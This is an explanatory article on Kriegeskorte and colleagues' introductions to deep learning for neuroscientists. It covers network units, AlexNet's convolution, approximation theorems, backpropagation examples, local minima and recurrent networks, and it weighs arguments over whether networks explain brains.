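# Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's introductions to deep learning for neuroscientists

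## The three introductions and the kind of model they teach

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is a neuroscientist at Columbia University who builds computer models of human vision and tests them against measurements of brain activity and behaviour. Around 2019 he and four co-authors published three introductions to deep learning for neuroscientists. Deep learning is a way of training artificial neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple elements that loosely resemble neurons. The training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections between these elements, so nobody has to write down rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence. The three texts explain deep learning and argue that the resulting networks can serve as models of how brains process information.

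Before joining Columbia, Kriegeskorte led a research programme at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge from 2009 to 2017, according to his lab's page, *Nikolaus Kriegeskorte*. He developed representational similarity analysis (2008) with Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini. The method compares a brain with a model by examining which pairs of stimuli produce similar or different activity patterns in each.

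The need for such texts arose from a reversal in computer vision. As Kriegeskorte recounts in *Deep Neural Networks* (2015), neural networks were popular in cognitive science and artificial intelligence in the 1980s, but they worked poorly on real problems such as vision and fell out of favour in the 1990s, when less brain-like methods gave better results. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet photograph-classification competition by a large margin. Three years later the error rates of such networks roughly matched those of people. Neuroscientists who trained between the 1990s and 2012 would have had little reason to learn the mathematics of neural networks, which were now the best programs for recognising objects.

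That 2015 article, thirty pages in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, is the first forerunner of the three introductions and contains a short primer of its own. The second, *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018), took up a complaint that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell had made in 1973. Newell said that psychologists were testing one yes-or-no question after another, and that the answers might never add up to an account of how the mind computes. He wanted complete models that perform the task in question. Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas thought that brain imaging had since repeated the mistake by asking, study after study, whether a given mental function could be located in the brain. In their view, cognitive science had models that perform tasks but were not grounded in biology, while computational neuroscience had biologically plausible components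 that did little by themselves. Artificial intelligence, they thought, could now provide the means to combine the two.

### The texts and their readers

Kriegeskorte and Golan's *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists in *Current Biology*, is the shortest of the three introductions. In six pages and four figures, it builds up the mathematics from a single unit to networks with loops. Almost all of the comparison with brains is on the last page. The primer is a good starting point for readers who want to know what a network computes and how training sets its connections.

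*Deep Neural Networks in Computational Neuroscience* (Kietzmann, McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2019), published in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Neuroscience*, is meant to persuade people who already use models to explain neural data that deep networks belong among their research tools. Its central point is that a researcher can directly manipulate a network's input statistics, structure, training objective and learning algorithm. What the units end up doing results from these four choices, so a researcher can change one and observe the effect.

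Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, wrote for readers who may never program a network at all. Their chapter fills some fourteen pages of the sixth edition of *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, a reference work of more than 1,100 pages that MIT Press published in 2020. They describe three levels of involvement, each demanding more technical skill than the one before:

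- Thinking with networks. A working network can settle what is possible in principle. Vision scientists had long disputed how far the brain could recognise objects in a single forward pass, without feedback, and networks without feedback turned out to name and outline objects in natural scenes to a large extent.
- Testing existing networks. Many trained networks are free to download, and a laboratory can compare their behaviour and internal activity with those of its human or animal subjects. Retraining the same network on other images or another task helps to separate the effect of its structure from the effect of its training.
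- Building new ones. Here the researcher varies the training data, the objective or the architecture to test a theory about the brain. Few laboratories have both the engineering and the experimental expertise, so Storrs and Kriegeskorte expect some to specialise in building models and others in testing them.

The chapter also surveys networks for language, reasoning and movement, but this part is dated. Its state-of-the-art language system is a Google translation program from 2016, and the appendix of courses and software lists Caffe, a programming framework that has since dropped out of use, among the leading ones. The basic explanations have aged much better. The research programme is now called "neuroconnectionism" in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Kietzmann and Kriegeskorte.

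### Between the neuron and the mind

All three texts deal with artificial neural networks, which are deliberately intermediate between biological and psychological models. Kriegeskorte and Golan open with the two extremes. Some neuroscientists simulate single neurons and their electrical dynamics in great detail. Some cognitive scientists write algorithms that make no reference to biological parts, such as sets of if-then rules operating on goals and stored facts. The units of artificial neural networks are crude, but biological neurons could plausibly do what they do, and large networks of these units perform tasks that people and animals perform.

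Kriegeskorte and Douglas draw the same idea as a map with biological fidelity on one axis and cognitive fidelity on the other. Models that do well on one have tended to do badly on the other, and the hope is that a model in the middle can improve on both. They concede that the map is a cartoon, since nobody has a definitive way to measure either kind of fidelity. The middle position is therefore a bet about research strategy. If the fine detail of neurons matters for cognition, the networks leave out something essential. If it doesn't, the detailed simulations include a lot of unnecessary detail. Even then, Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect researchers to need detailed models to explain how tissue carries out the computation.

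### The unit

Kriegeskorte speaks of units, not neurons, to keep the abstraction apart from the cell. A unit receives a number from each of its inputs and multiplies each by a weight, which sets how strongly, and with which sign, that input counts. It adds up the products and then adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the preactivation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then passes z through an activation function f, and its output is y = f(z).

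A unit might have two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. When both inputs are 1, the preactivation is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When only the second is 1, it is −1.5. The unit's output depends on f. The earliest models used a threshold, which gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A rectified linear function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, so it gives 0.5 and 0. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, gives about 0.62 and 0.18. The bias acts like the weight of an extra input that is always 1, so raising it makes the unit respond more readily whatever the other inputs are. The choice of f matters for training because, with a hard threshold, a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, so there is nothing to indicate which way a learning procedure should adjust the weight.

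Kriegeskorte and Golan also interpret the weighted sum as a measure of how well the input matches a pattern stored in the weights, which is probably the primer's most useful idea for a newcomer. With weights of 3 and 4, the inputs (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) yield 25, 24 and 15, leaving the bias aside. These inputs are equally strong, in that the squares of their values add up to 25. Among inputs of a given strength, the one with the same proportions as the weights gives the largest sum. But the sum also depends on strength. The input (10, 0) matches the stored pattern no better than (5, 0) does, yet it yields 30, more than the perfect match (3, 4). A strong response can therefore come from a good match or just from a strong input. The idea has an old biological motive. A neuron reduces a complicated pattern of inputs to one of two outcomes, firing or not firing, and early theorists took this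 to be an elementary act of categorisation.

Units are arranged in layers. In the primer's first example, two input units feed three hidden units, which feed two output units, for a total of twelve weights. The network computes y = f(W₂ · f(W₁ · x)), where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into the hidden and output layers, and biases are left out for brevity. Each output unit compares the pattern of activity in the hidden layer with its stored weights, just as each hidden unit does with the input. A network with more than one hidden layer counts as deep.

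The introductions acknowledge that their models omit much of the biology of real neurons. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, whereas a unit outputs a single number. Storrs and Kriegeskorte liken this number to the firing rate of an idealised neuron that responds instantly, never tires and needs no pause between spikes. In his 2015 article, Kriegeskorte adds that such models ignore the computations within a neuron's branches, the differences between types of neuron, and the contribution of glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. Units also tend to break Dale's law, the rule that a neuron has the same chemical action at all its connections. One unit may excite a second and inhibit a third, where a brain would need a separate inhibitory cell to relay the signal. This seems fairly harmless, since a modeller could add the relay cells. The absence of spikes is harder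 to judge, and Kriegeskorte acknowledged in 2015 that opinions diverged on whether brain theory would ultimately need more biological detail.

### Three kinds of training

A network's weights store what it has learned. They usually start as small random numbers, and training changes them step by step to reduce a cost function. The kind of learning determines what the cost function measures.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the desired output, such as a photograph with the word "dog", and training reduces the mismatch between that output and the network's own. AlexNet and the translation systems of the 2010s learned this way. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The standard example is the autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input at its output after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Because the middle layer has too few units to copy everything,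 the network has to find regularities that let it compress the input. Kriegeskorte points out that the training algorithm is the same as in supervised learning, except that the target is the input itself instead of a label. Storrs and Kriegeskorte also classify a network that reads text and predicts the next character as unsupervised.

In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, for example in a video game, and learns which ones lead to reward. This comes closest to an animal's situation, but rewards may be rare, and each one gives little information about which weights to change. An autoencoder for images, by contrast, gets a training signal from every pixel.

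No infant receives millions of labelled photographs, so Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that a network trained on labels may model how the adult visual system processes an image but does not model how that system develops and learns.

### Convolution and AlexNet

Connecting every unit in a network's first layer to every pixel of an image would take too many weights. AlexNet's input, as Kriegeskorte and Golan describe it, is an image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers. Its first layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 units, so full connection would require about 45 billion weights in that layer alone.

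Convolutional networks avoid this in two ways. First, each unit receives input only from a small patch of the image, its receptive field. In AlexNet's first layer, this patch measures 11 by 11 pixels, which with three colours gives 363 weights per unit. Second, units at different positions share weights. The layer has 96 feature maps, each a grid of 55 by 55 units, and all the units in one map apply the same 363 weights, called a filter, to different patches. One map might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur, another to blobs of a certain colour. Sliding a filter across an image like this is a mathematical operation called convolution.

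The course notes of Stanford University's CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, calculate how many weights a convolutional layer needs with and without sharing. If 290,400 units each had their own 363 weights, the layer would need about 105 million. Sharing reduces this by a factor of 3,025, the number of positions in a map, to 96 × 363 = 34,848.

The notes also address a discrepancy between the introductions over the width of the input image. The filters move in steps of four pixels, so an image 227 pixels wide gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along one edge. Kriegeskorte's 2015 article, like the original AlexNet paper, gives the width as 224 pixels, which does not produce a whole number. The guess in the CS231n notes is that Krizhevsky padded the image with three extra pixels and did not mention it.

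AlexNet's higher layers represent more features at fewer positions. The second layer has only 27 by 27 positions but 256 feature maps, and its filters combine the features of the first layer instead of pixels. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the image has little effect. From the sixth layer on, the units are no longer arranged in maps, and each receives input from the whole preceding layer. The sixth layer has 4,096 units, and the eighth and last has 1,000, one for each category. The whole network has around 658,000 units. Storrs and Kriegeskorte compare this with the roughly 630,000 neurons in a cube of human cortex three millimetres wide, but warn that the comparison overstates the network's complexity because a neuron is far more complex than a unit.

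Small receptive fields and a hierarchy of layers have clear counterparts in the primate visual system, but weight sharing matches it less closely. Kriegeskorte and Golan allow that weight sharing may not reflect anything innate, and defend it as an idealisation of what development and learning produce, because early visual areas extract similar features across the visual field. The brain's arrangement is less regular than AlexNet's, though, and even engineers drop weight sharing where it does not suit the images. If every picture shows a centred face, for example, a filter for eyes is of little use near the chin.

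## How the introductions explain what networks can compute and how they learn

The *Current Biology* primer by Kriegeskorte and Golan distinguishes what a network could compute with the right weights from how training can find those weights, two questions that are easy to confuse. Most of its claims about both are correct, but several depend on conditions that a six-page text has little room to explain.

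### Why a hidden layer needs a nonlinearity

If units simply output their weighted sums, a hidden layer doesn't expand what the network can compute. With W₁ and W₂ again as the two tables of weights, the network computes W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so a network with no hidden layer could do the same job with the single table W₂W₁. The same is true of a hundred layers. Such a network can't compute whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ, because no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden units with the rectifier r, which replaces negative values with 0, are enough, since r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁) is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

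Kriegeskorte and Golan picture each hidden unit as a ramp over the space of possible inputs. The weights set the ramp's direction and steepness, and the bias shifts it back or forth. The output unit adds the ramps together. With a single input x, three ramps make a bump:

b(x) = r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2)

Below x = 0 all three terms are zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first is active, and the sum rises to 1. Beyond 1 the second term reverses the slope, and the sum falls at the same rate to zero at x = 2. Beyond 2 the third term cancels the downward slope, so the sum stays at zero. At x = 5, for example, the terms are 5, −8 and 3.

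A row of such bumps can approximate any smooth curve. If there is a bump at every whole number, as high as the curve is there, neighbouring bumps overlap and their sum joins these points on the curve with straight lines. For the curve x², the largest error is 0.25, and it drops to 0.0625 if the bumps are half as wide and half as far apart.

This is the intuition behind the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White in a separate paper. For any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

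The primer doesn't mention that the theorem applies only to bounded regions, which matters for its own illustration. Kriegeskorte and Golan describe combining ramps to select one compact patch of a two-dimensional input space, then tiling the whole space with such patches. But each ramp extends sideways forever, and Wang and Qu (2019), in *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains*, proved that a single hidden layer of the usual units cannot produce an isolated patch on the infinite plane, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A second layer of rectifiers can. The expression r(b(x₁) + b(x₂) − 1), where r is a rectifier and b is a bump built from rectifiers, peaks at 1 when both inputs are 1 and is zero unless both lie between 0 and 2. In the primer's figure, the output unit also has a nonlinearity, which can remove the activity outside the patch in the same way.

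A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't specify how many units the network needs. A grid with ten patches along each input dimension has 100 patches for two inputs and 10ⁿ for n inputs, and AlexNet has 154,587 inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a network fitted to some examples will respond sensibly to others.

### What more layers add

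Kriegeskorte and Golan compare a network with one hidden layer to a lookup table whose entries overlap. A deep network can do better because later layers reuse what earlier ones have computed. For instance, a network with units for edges can use the same edges to detect wheels, windows and faces.

Deep networks can multiply many inputs with far fewer units than shallow ones. In *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) proved that a network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n inputs to any desired precision, while a deep network needs at most 4n. For 20 inputs, the shallow network needs 1,048,576 units and the deep network needs at most 80.

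The deep network is built from small modules of four units, each of which multiplies two numbers. If the activation function f is smooth and curved at zero, then f(s) + f(−s) is, for small s, a constant plus a multiple of s². Four units can therefore be combined to give (x + y)² and (x − y)², whose difference is 4xy. The network multiplies its inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen inputs require 15 multiplications, or 60 units in four layers, whereas a single hidden layer would need 65,536 units. Most of this reduction comes from adding a second layer. If the first layer multiplies the inputs in groups of four and the second multiplies the four results, 80 units are enough. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no network of intermediate depth can do much better than this kind of construction.

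Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the rectifier. A rectifier network's output consists of flat pieces, so the network needs more pieces to follow a curved function more closely. But when Rolnick and Tegmark trained networks to multiply 20 numbers, rectifiers gave results similar to those of a smooth activation function.

The standard example for rectifiers is a sawtooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds it from a "tent", r(2r(x) − 4r(x − ½)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the tent's output into a second copy gives two teeth, and adding a third copy gives four. Ten copies use 30 units and produce 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight pieces. In a single hidden layer each unit can add only one bend, so a shallow network needs more than a thousand units to compute the same function. Matus Telgarsky proved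 in 2016 that shallow networks cannot even approximate certain functions of this type without exponentially many units, according to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026).

How much these results favour depth depends on how network size is measured. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the sawtooth advantage disappears if the measure is the overall size of the weights instead of the number of units, because the teeth get steeper with every copy and a network of any depth needs very large weights to produce them. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any rectifier network, however deep, if their width is unlimited. One hidden layer is not enough, since it cannot exactly compute the largest of three numbers.

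The advantage of depth is therefore efficiency. The primer claims that deep networks capture "many natural functions" with fewer units, and proofs support this for products and other functions composed of simpler ones. Recognising a dog in a photograph plausibly has this kind of structure, and the practical success of deep networks supports the idea, but these theorems do not prove it. Rolnick and Tegmark also warn that a network able to compute a function may not be able to learn it. For some simple functions, a network of modest size would be enough, but finding its weights would take exponentially more resources.

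### Backpropagation

The primer introduces learning by first describing two methods that are too slow. One is to change the weights at random and keep any change that helps. The other is to nudge each weight separately and see whether the error goes down, but a network with a million weights would have to run a million times for each update. Backpropagation obtains the same information for all the weights from one forward pass and one backward pass.

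The rule that Kriegeskorte and Golan give for a single weight is:

derivative of the cost = activity of the source unit × sensitivity of the cost to the target unit's preactivation

Both factors make intuitive sense. The weight makes no difference if the source unit is silent, because the connection then has nothing to transmit, or if the target's preactivation has no effect on the cost.

The smallest useful example is a chain with one input, one hidden rectifier and one linear output, without biases. The input is x = 2 and the first weight is w₁ = 0.5, so the hidden unit has a preactivation of 1 and an activity of h = 1. The second weight is w₂ = 3, so the output is 3. If the target is 1 and the cost is half the squared error, the cost is ½(3 − 1)² = 2. The backward pass then goes as follows:

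- The sensitivity of the cost to the output is the error, 3 − 1 = 2. Because the output unit is linear, its preactivation has the same sensitivity.
- The derivative for w₂ is the hidden unit's activity times this sensitivity, 1 × 2 = 2.
- A small rise in the hidden unit's activity raises the output three times as much, so the sensitivity there is 3 × 2 = 6. The rectifier has a slope of 1 for positive values, which leaves the 6 unchanged at the preactivation.
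- The derivative for w₁ is the input times this sensitivity, 2 × 6 = 12.

Both derivatives are positive, so both weights should go down. Subtracting 0.01 times each derivative gives w₂ = 2.98 and w₁ = 0.38. The output falls to about 2.26 and the cost to about 0.80. Extrapolating from the starting derivatives would give a cost of 0.52, but the derivatives change as the weights move, so training takes many small steps.

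A step ten times as large makes w₁ = −0.7, so the hidden unit's preactivation is −1.4 and its activity is zero. The output is now 0, and the cost falls to 0.5. But the derivative for w₂ is zero because the hidden unit is inactive, and the derivative for w₁ is zero because the rectifier is flat for negative inputs. The network can learn nothing more from this example, even though other weights would bring the cost to zero.

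In a larger network a hidden unit usually feeds many others, and its sensitivity is the sum of the contributions passed back through all its outgoing connections. The algorithm saves computation by calculating each sensitivity once and reusing it for every weight closer to the input.

Researchers knew all this in the 1980s, but their results were disappointing, which Kriegeskorte and Golan blame mainly on a lack of computing power and data. They credit the later success to graphics processors and web-scale data sets, and say that rectified units and better initialisation and normalisation also helped.

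### Stochastic gradient descent and local minima

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. The aim is to reduce the total loss over all training examples, but computing its derivatives exactly requires running the whole training set through the network for every small step. Using a single example takes little computation but gives a noisy estimate of the direction. The usual compromise is to use a small random batch. Averaging over 100 examples makes the estimate about ten times as precise as using one, and another tenfold improvement would take 10,000 examples. Because the direction depends on which examples are randomly chosen, the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

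A network trained this way might get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although much better weights exist elsewhere. Kriegeskorte and Golan argue that this is unlikely, because a network with so many weights has many directions in which to escape. They cite Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) for this claim. They add that saddle points, where the cost is level but not at a minimum, cause more trouble in practice.

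That paper provides much weaker support than the primer suggests. Its main theorem is that in linear networks trained on squared error, every local minimum is as good as the best. Such networks can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have. To extend the result to rectifiers, Kawaguchi assumed that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the input. Averaging over the random switches leaves a linear network. In a real network, the input determines which units are active. Kawaguchi acknowledged that the assumption was unrealistic and that the theory did not yet apply directly to practice.

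The theorem also doesn't depend on high dimensionality, since it holds for hidden layers of any width, including a single unit. The argument about escape routes comes from a different line of work. If the cost surface at a level point were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, the chance that it would curve up in 20 out of 20 directions would be about one in a million. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace the more careful versions of this idea to an analogy with disordered magnetic materials called spin glasses. They note that nobody has verified its assumptions, including independence, for the networks people use.

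Later theory contradicts any general claim that poor local minima don't exist. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, constructed such minima for networks of any depth and almost any width. This refuted an older theorem that sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer have none. Their construction requires specially chosen target outputs for deep networks with smooth activation functions, but it works with typical data for rectifiers. The simplest example they mention has one weight and the cost (1 − r(w))². The cost stays at 1 for every negative w, although it is 0 at w = 1. The oversized step in the worked example above also ended in a flat region like this one.

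Ding and colleagues conclude only that the absence of bad minima cannot be the reason wide networks are easy to train. Their simple example also shows that a poor minimum need not be surrounded by higher costs. Raising w from −1 to 0 leaves the cost unchanged, and raising it further lowers the cost, so w can reach the best solution without the cost ever rising. Gradient descent doesn't follow this path because the gradient is zero where the cost is flat. Huang and Deng report that Quynh Nguyen has proved a similar general result for rectifier networks with enough surplus units. In these networks, the sets of weights with a cost below any given level form one connected region, so no barrier of higher cost separates a poor solution from a good one.

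Another of the primer's arguments has held up better. For any set of weights, many others compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent ways. Training may therefore lead to any of a very large number of equally good solutions. Experiments that Huang and Deng review support this view. After researchers matched up the hidden units of separately trained networks, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with almost no rise in error. Kriegeskorte and Golan seem to be right that poor local minima are seldom the main obstacle for large networks, but Kawaguchi's theorem doesn't explain why.

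They also mention that the randomness of the batches may help a network generalise to new examples. A common explanation is that the noise is strongest where the cost surface is sharply curved, and so drives the weights towards flatter regions, where small errors in the weights matter less. However, rescaling the weights can change the shape of the surface without changing what the network does. In the worked example, w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.3 give the same output for every input as the original 0.5 and 3, but the derivatives are 1.2 and 20 instead of 12 and 2. Simple measures of flatness therefore cannot predict generalisation by themselves. Huang and Deng discuss measures that avoid this problem, but also note that the noise can favour sharper regions when the training labels contain certain kinds of error.

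### Networks with loops

In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one moment depends on their activity a moment earlier. A simple version is hₜ = f(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ), where hₜ is the units' activity at time step t, xₜ is the current input, W holds the weights between the units, and U holds the weights from the input. By reusing its units, the network can carry out a longer chain of operations than a single pass would allow. It also has a memory, which makes it suitable for speech, video and the control of movement. Kriegeskorte and Golan write that reusing the weights can also help with still images, where a recurrent network may outperform a feedforward network (one without loops) that has the same number of parameters.

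To explain how a recurrent network learns, the introductions unfold it in time. Each time step becomes a layer of a feedforward network, and every layer has the same weights. Backpropagation then runs through these layers as before and is called backpropagation through time. The only difference is that each weight occurs in every layer, so its derivative is the sum of the contributions from all the layers.

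A single linear unit that feeds only itself illustrates the sum. Its activity starts at 1 and its weight is w = 2, so its activity is 2 after one step and 4 after two. By the primer's rule, the connection in the second step contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the derivative of the final activity, and the connection in the first step contributes 1 × 2 = 2. The total of 4 is correct because the final activity is w², whose derivative is 2w.

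The same unit has a problem that the primer doesn't mention. After 20 steps, a change in the starting activity is multiplied by w²⁰, which is about one millionth for w = 0.5 and more than 3,000 for w = 1.5. The training signal from distant events therefore tends to vanish or explode, and engineers have put much of their work on recurrent networks into preventing this.

Kriegeskorte and Golan call recurrent networks universal approximators of dynamical systems, citing a 2006 proof by Anton Schäfer and Hans-Georg Zimmermann. A dynamical system is anything whose present state and input determine its next state, such as a swinging pendulum. The rule that takes one state to the next is a function, so a large enough network can approximate it, and feeding each result back in lets the network continue on its own. As with the theorem for feedforward networks, there is no guarantee that the network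 will be a reasonable size or that training will succeed. Errors can also grow over time. If the system doubles any small discrepancy at each step, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps, so a network that closely matches the rule may still end up far from the system's actual trajectory.

The 2019 primer does not cover the transformer, a 2017 design that became the basis of modern language models. A transformer takes in many words together and computes from their content how strongly each should influence the others, instead of passing a memory from word to word. In the networks that Kriegeskorte and Golan describe, a trained connection has the same strength whatever the input. Transformers also learn by backpropagation and gradient descent, so the primer's explanation of those methods applies to them unchanged.

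## Why the authors think networks can explain brains, and the objections they answer

Training on a task is also central to the case for networks as models of the brain, which Kietzmann, McClure and Kriegeskorte set out in their Oxford article. A program that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to store a great deal of knowledge about what they look like, and a network stores it in its weights. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network from 2014, has 138 million. Brain recordings are far too scarce to determine so many values. An experimenter who recorded 200 neurons while showing an animal 5,000 images would get a million numbers, or one for every 60 parameters in AlexNet, and many of them would be noisy or redundant.

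Kietzmann and colleagues therefore train the network on a task and keep the brain data for testing. The network first learns to name objects in photographs, which are available in the millions. The researcher then freezes the weights and compares the network's internal activity with the brain's. The network wasn't trained on the brain recordings, so any resemblance can't come from fitting it to them. Some fitting may still be necessary to relate the network's activity to the brain's. An encoding model predicts each measured brain response as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities, so using AlexNet's sixth layer requires fitting 4,096 new weights per neuron. Representational similarity analysis, in its basic form, avoids this step because it only compares which stimuli produce similar activity in each system.

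The argument assumes that a difficult task has few possible solutions, so a network and a brain that both solve it are likely to have something in common. That assumption may be wrong. Storrs and Kriegeskorte concede that good performance on a human task is not strong evidence that a network performs it the way humans do, and Kriegeskorte and Golan agree. A network that performs the task is a candidate model of the brain, but only detailed comparison with brains and behaviour can show whether it is a good one.

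### The black-box objection

One objection is that predicting the brain is not the same as explaining it. Storrs and Kriegeskorte credit the neuroscientist Kendrick Kay with a 2017 version of it. A network with 60 million learned parameters may predict the activity of a brain area and still be as hard to understand as the area itself.

Part of the Oxford article's reply is that simplicity should decide only between models that predict equally well. A short formula that can't recognise a dog is not a better theory of dog recognition than a long one that can. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers small models on principle, but Kay is worried about understanding, and the model that predicts best may still be incomprehensible. Storrs and Kriegeskorte accept this, writing that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied until they can describe more concisely how a network works.

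Kietzmann and colleagues give a better answer, which is that an experimenter can manipulate all four of the choices that shape a network. Storrs and Kriegeskorte illustrate this for the input and the objective. Sixteen-layer networks developed strikingly different features depending on whether they learned to categorise objects or to identify faces. Another network learned only to classify scenes, yet some of its units came to respond selectively to objects, so a system can acquire object detectors without being trained to detect objects. Researchers can't run the equivalent experiment on people, because they can't raise the same person twice with different visual experience.

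Such experiments show why a network has a certain property, but researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it computes its answer. This is much easier in a network than in a brain. An experimenter can record every unit's response to millions of images, remove any set of units and put them back, or use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel should change to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. In one network that had learned only to predict the next character in reviews, researchers found a single unit whose activity indicated whether the review was favourable.

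### A network reduced to a formula

Finding out what one unit responds to falls far short of an explanation. The most convincing example in Storrs and Kriegeskorte's chapter, from research on depth perception, goes further. Because the eyes are a few centimetres apart, an object appears at slightly different places in the left and right images, and the size of this offset, called the disparity, indicates the object's depth. On the standard account, the brain must work out which points in the two images come from the same point in the world. But many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond best when the two eyes see different patterns, which no single object would produce. It was unclear what these neurons were for.

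In *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) trained a network on 32,300 image pairs to judge whether a surface was near or far. The network had 28 filters, each with a left-eye and a right-eye part, and 21,254 learned parameters. It classified 99.23% of new images correctly. Most of its filters, like the puzzling neurons, preferred different patterns in the two eyes. Removing the seven filters that came closest to detecting the same pattern in both eyes did not hurt accuracy, although removing seven at random usually did.

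The mismatched filters turned out to supply evidence against wrong depths. Goncalves and Welchman captured the strategy in one line:

log L(δ) = Σᵢ rᵢ cᵢ(δ)

L(δ) is the likelihood of a disparity δ, rᵢ is the activity of unit i, and cᵢ(δ) measures how well the unit's left and right filters match when one of them shifts by δ. Suppose a unit has an activity of 3, and its filters match at an offset of 2 pixels (c = 1) but are opposites at an offset of 6 (c = −1). The unit then adds 3 to the evidence for a disparity of 2 and subtracts 3 from the evidence for 6. Nobody gave the network this rule, but its learned output weights followed the rule closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

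Weighing evidence for and against each depth also accounts for some older findings. When every bright dot in one eye's image is dark in the other's, V1 neurons respond weakly and their depth preference reverses. People judge depth more accurately in patterns that mix bright and dark dots than in patterns with only one kind. The network behaved similarly in both cases, although its training images contained no dot patterns.

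Storrs and Kriegeskorte slightly overstate the result when they write that the network relied primarily on suppressing incorrect matches, since Goncalves and Welchman describe a combination of detection and suppression. The network was also small, with one layer of filters between the images and the output, so it was not deep by the introductions' own definition, and it made a single either-or judgement. The study is good evidence that training a network can lead researchers to a strategy they can then write down, but it leaves open whether they could do the same with AlexNet, which has eight layers.

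### Whether an explanation has to be simple

Kriegeskorte himself had doubts about this in 2015. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues quote his warning that researchers should prepare for "mechanisms that elude a concise mathematical description and an intuitive understanding".

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that neuroscientists face a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. She compared two ways of estimating an arm's movement from activity in the motor cortex. The older one, from 1986, is a simple algorithm that makes false assumptions but is easy to grasp. The newer one, from 2012, is a recurrent network that predicts better but is hard to understand. She thought writing out the network's equations by hand would not help much, because they contain too many terms.

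Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help people understand the brain. On their account, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict roughly what it will do without exact calculation, answer many different questions about it, and describe how to intervene in it. A complicated model can improve all three abilities once someone has analysed it. This seems right, and it removes the supposed trade-off in principle. But the reply depends on the analysis being feasible, as they acknowledge explicitly.

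Colaço and colleagues think the yes-or-no question of whether networks explain brains is badly posed. A network might explain the order in which the visual system processes an image without explaining how the system learned to do so. They also point out that a network's relation to the brain could remain obscure even if the network itself were perfectly transparent, so better tools for looking inside networks don't solve that problem. For example, a weighted sum of 4,096 units can predict a neuron's firing without making it obvious what those units have to do with the neuron.

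### What the models leave out

Other neuroscientists think that artificial networks are too simple because they omit much of what real neurons do. Kietzmann and colleagues reply that a model should start with the minimum needed to perform the task, and that experiments should then determine which biological details matter. This reply is reasonable as long as researchers go on to test those details. The results so far differ from one detail to the next.

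The strongest case is for including recurrence in the models. The cortex has many connections that run backwards or sideways, and Storrs and Kriegeskorte report that adding such connections to networks substantially improves recognition in difficult conditions. Colaço and colleagues add that models need recurrence to capture how neural responses change over time.

The importance of spikes is less certain, because nobody has settled how much object recognition depends on their timing. A spiking model can use the timing of pulses as well as their rate, but a spike is all or nothing, so it makes gradient-based training difficult in the same way a hard threshold does.

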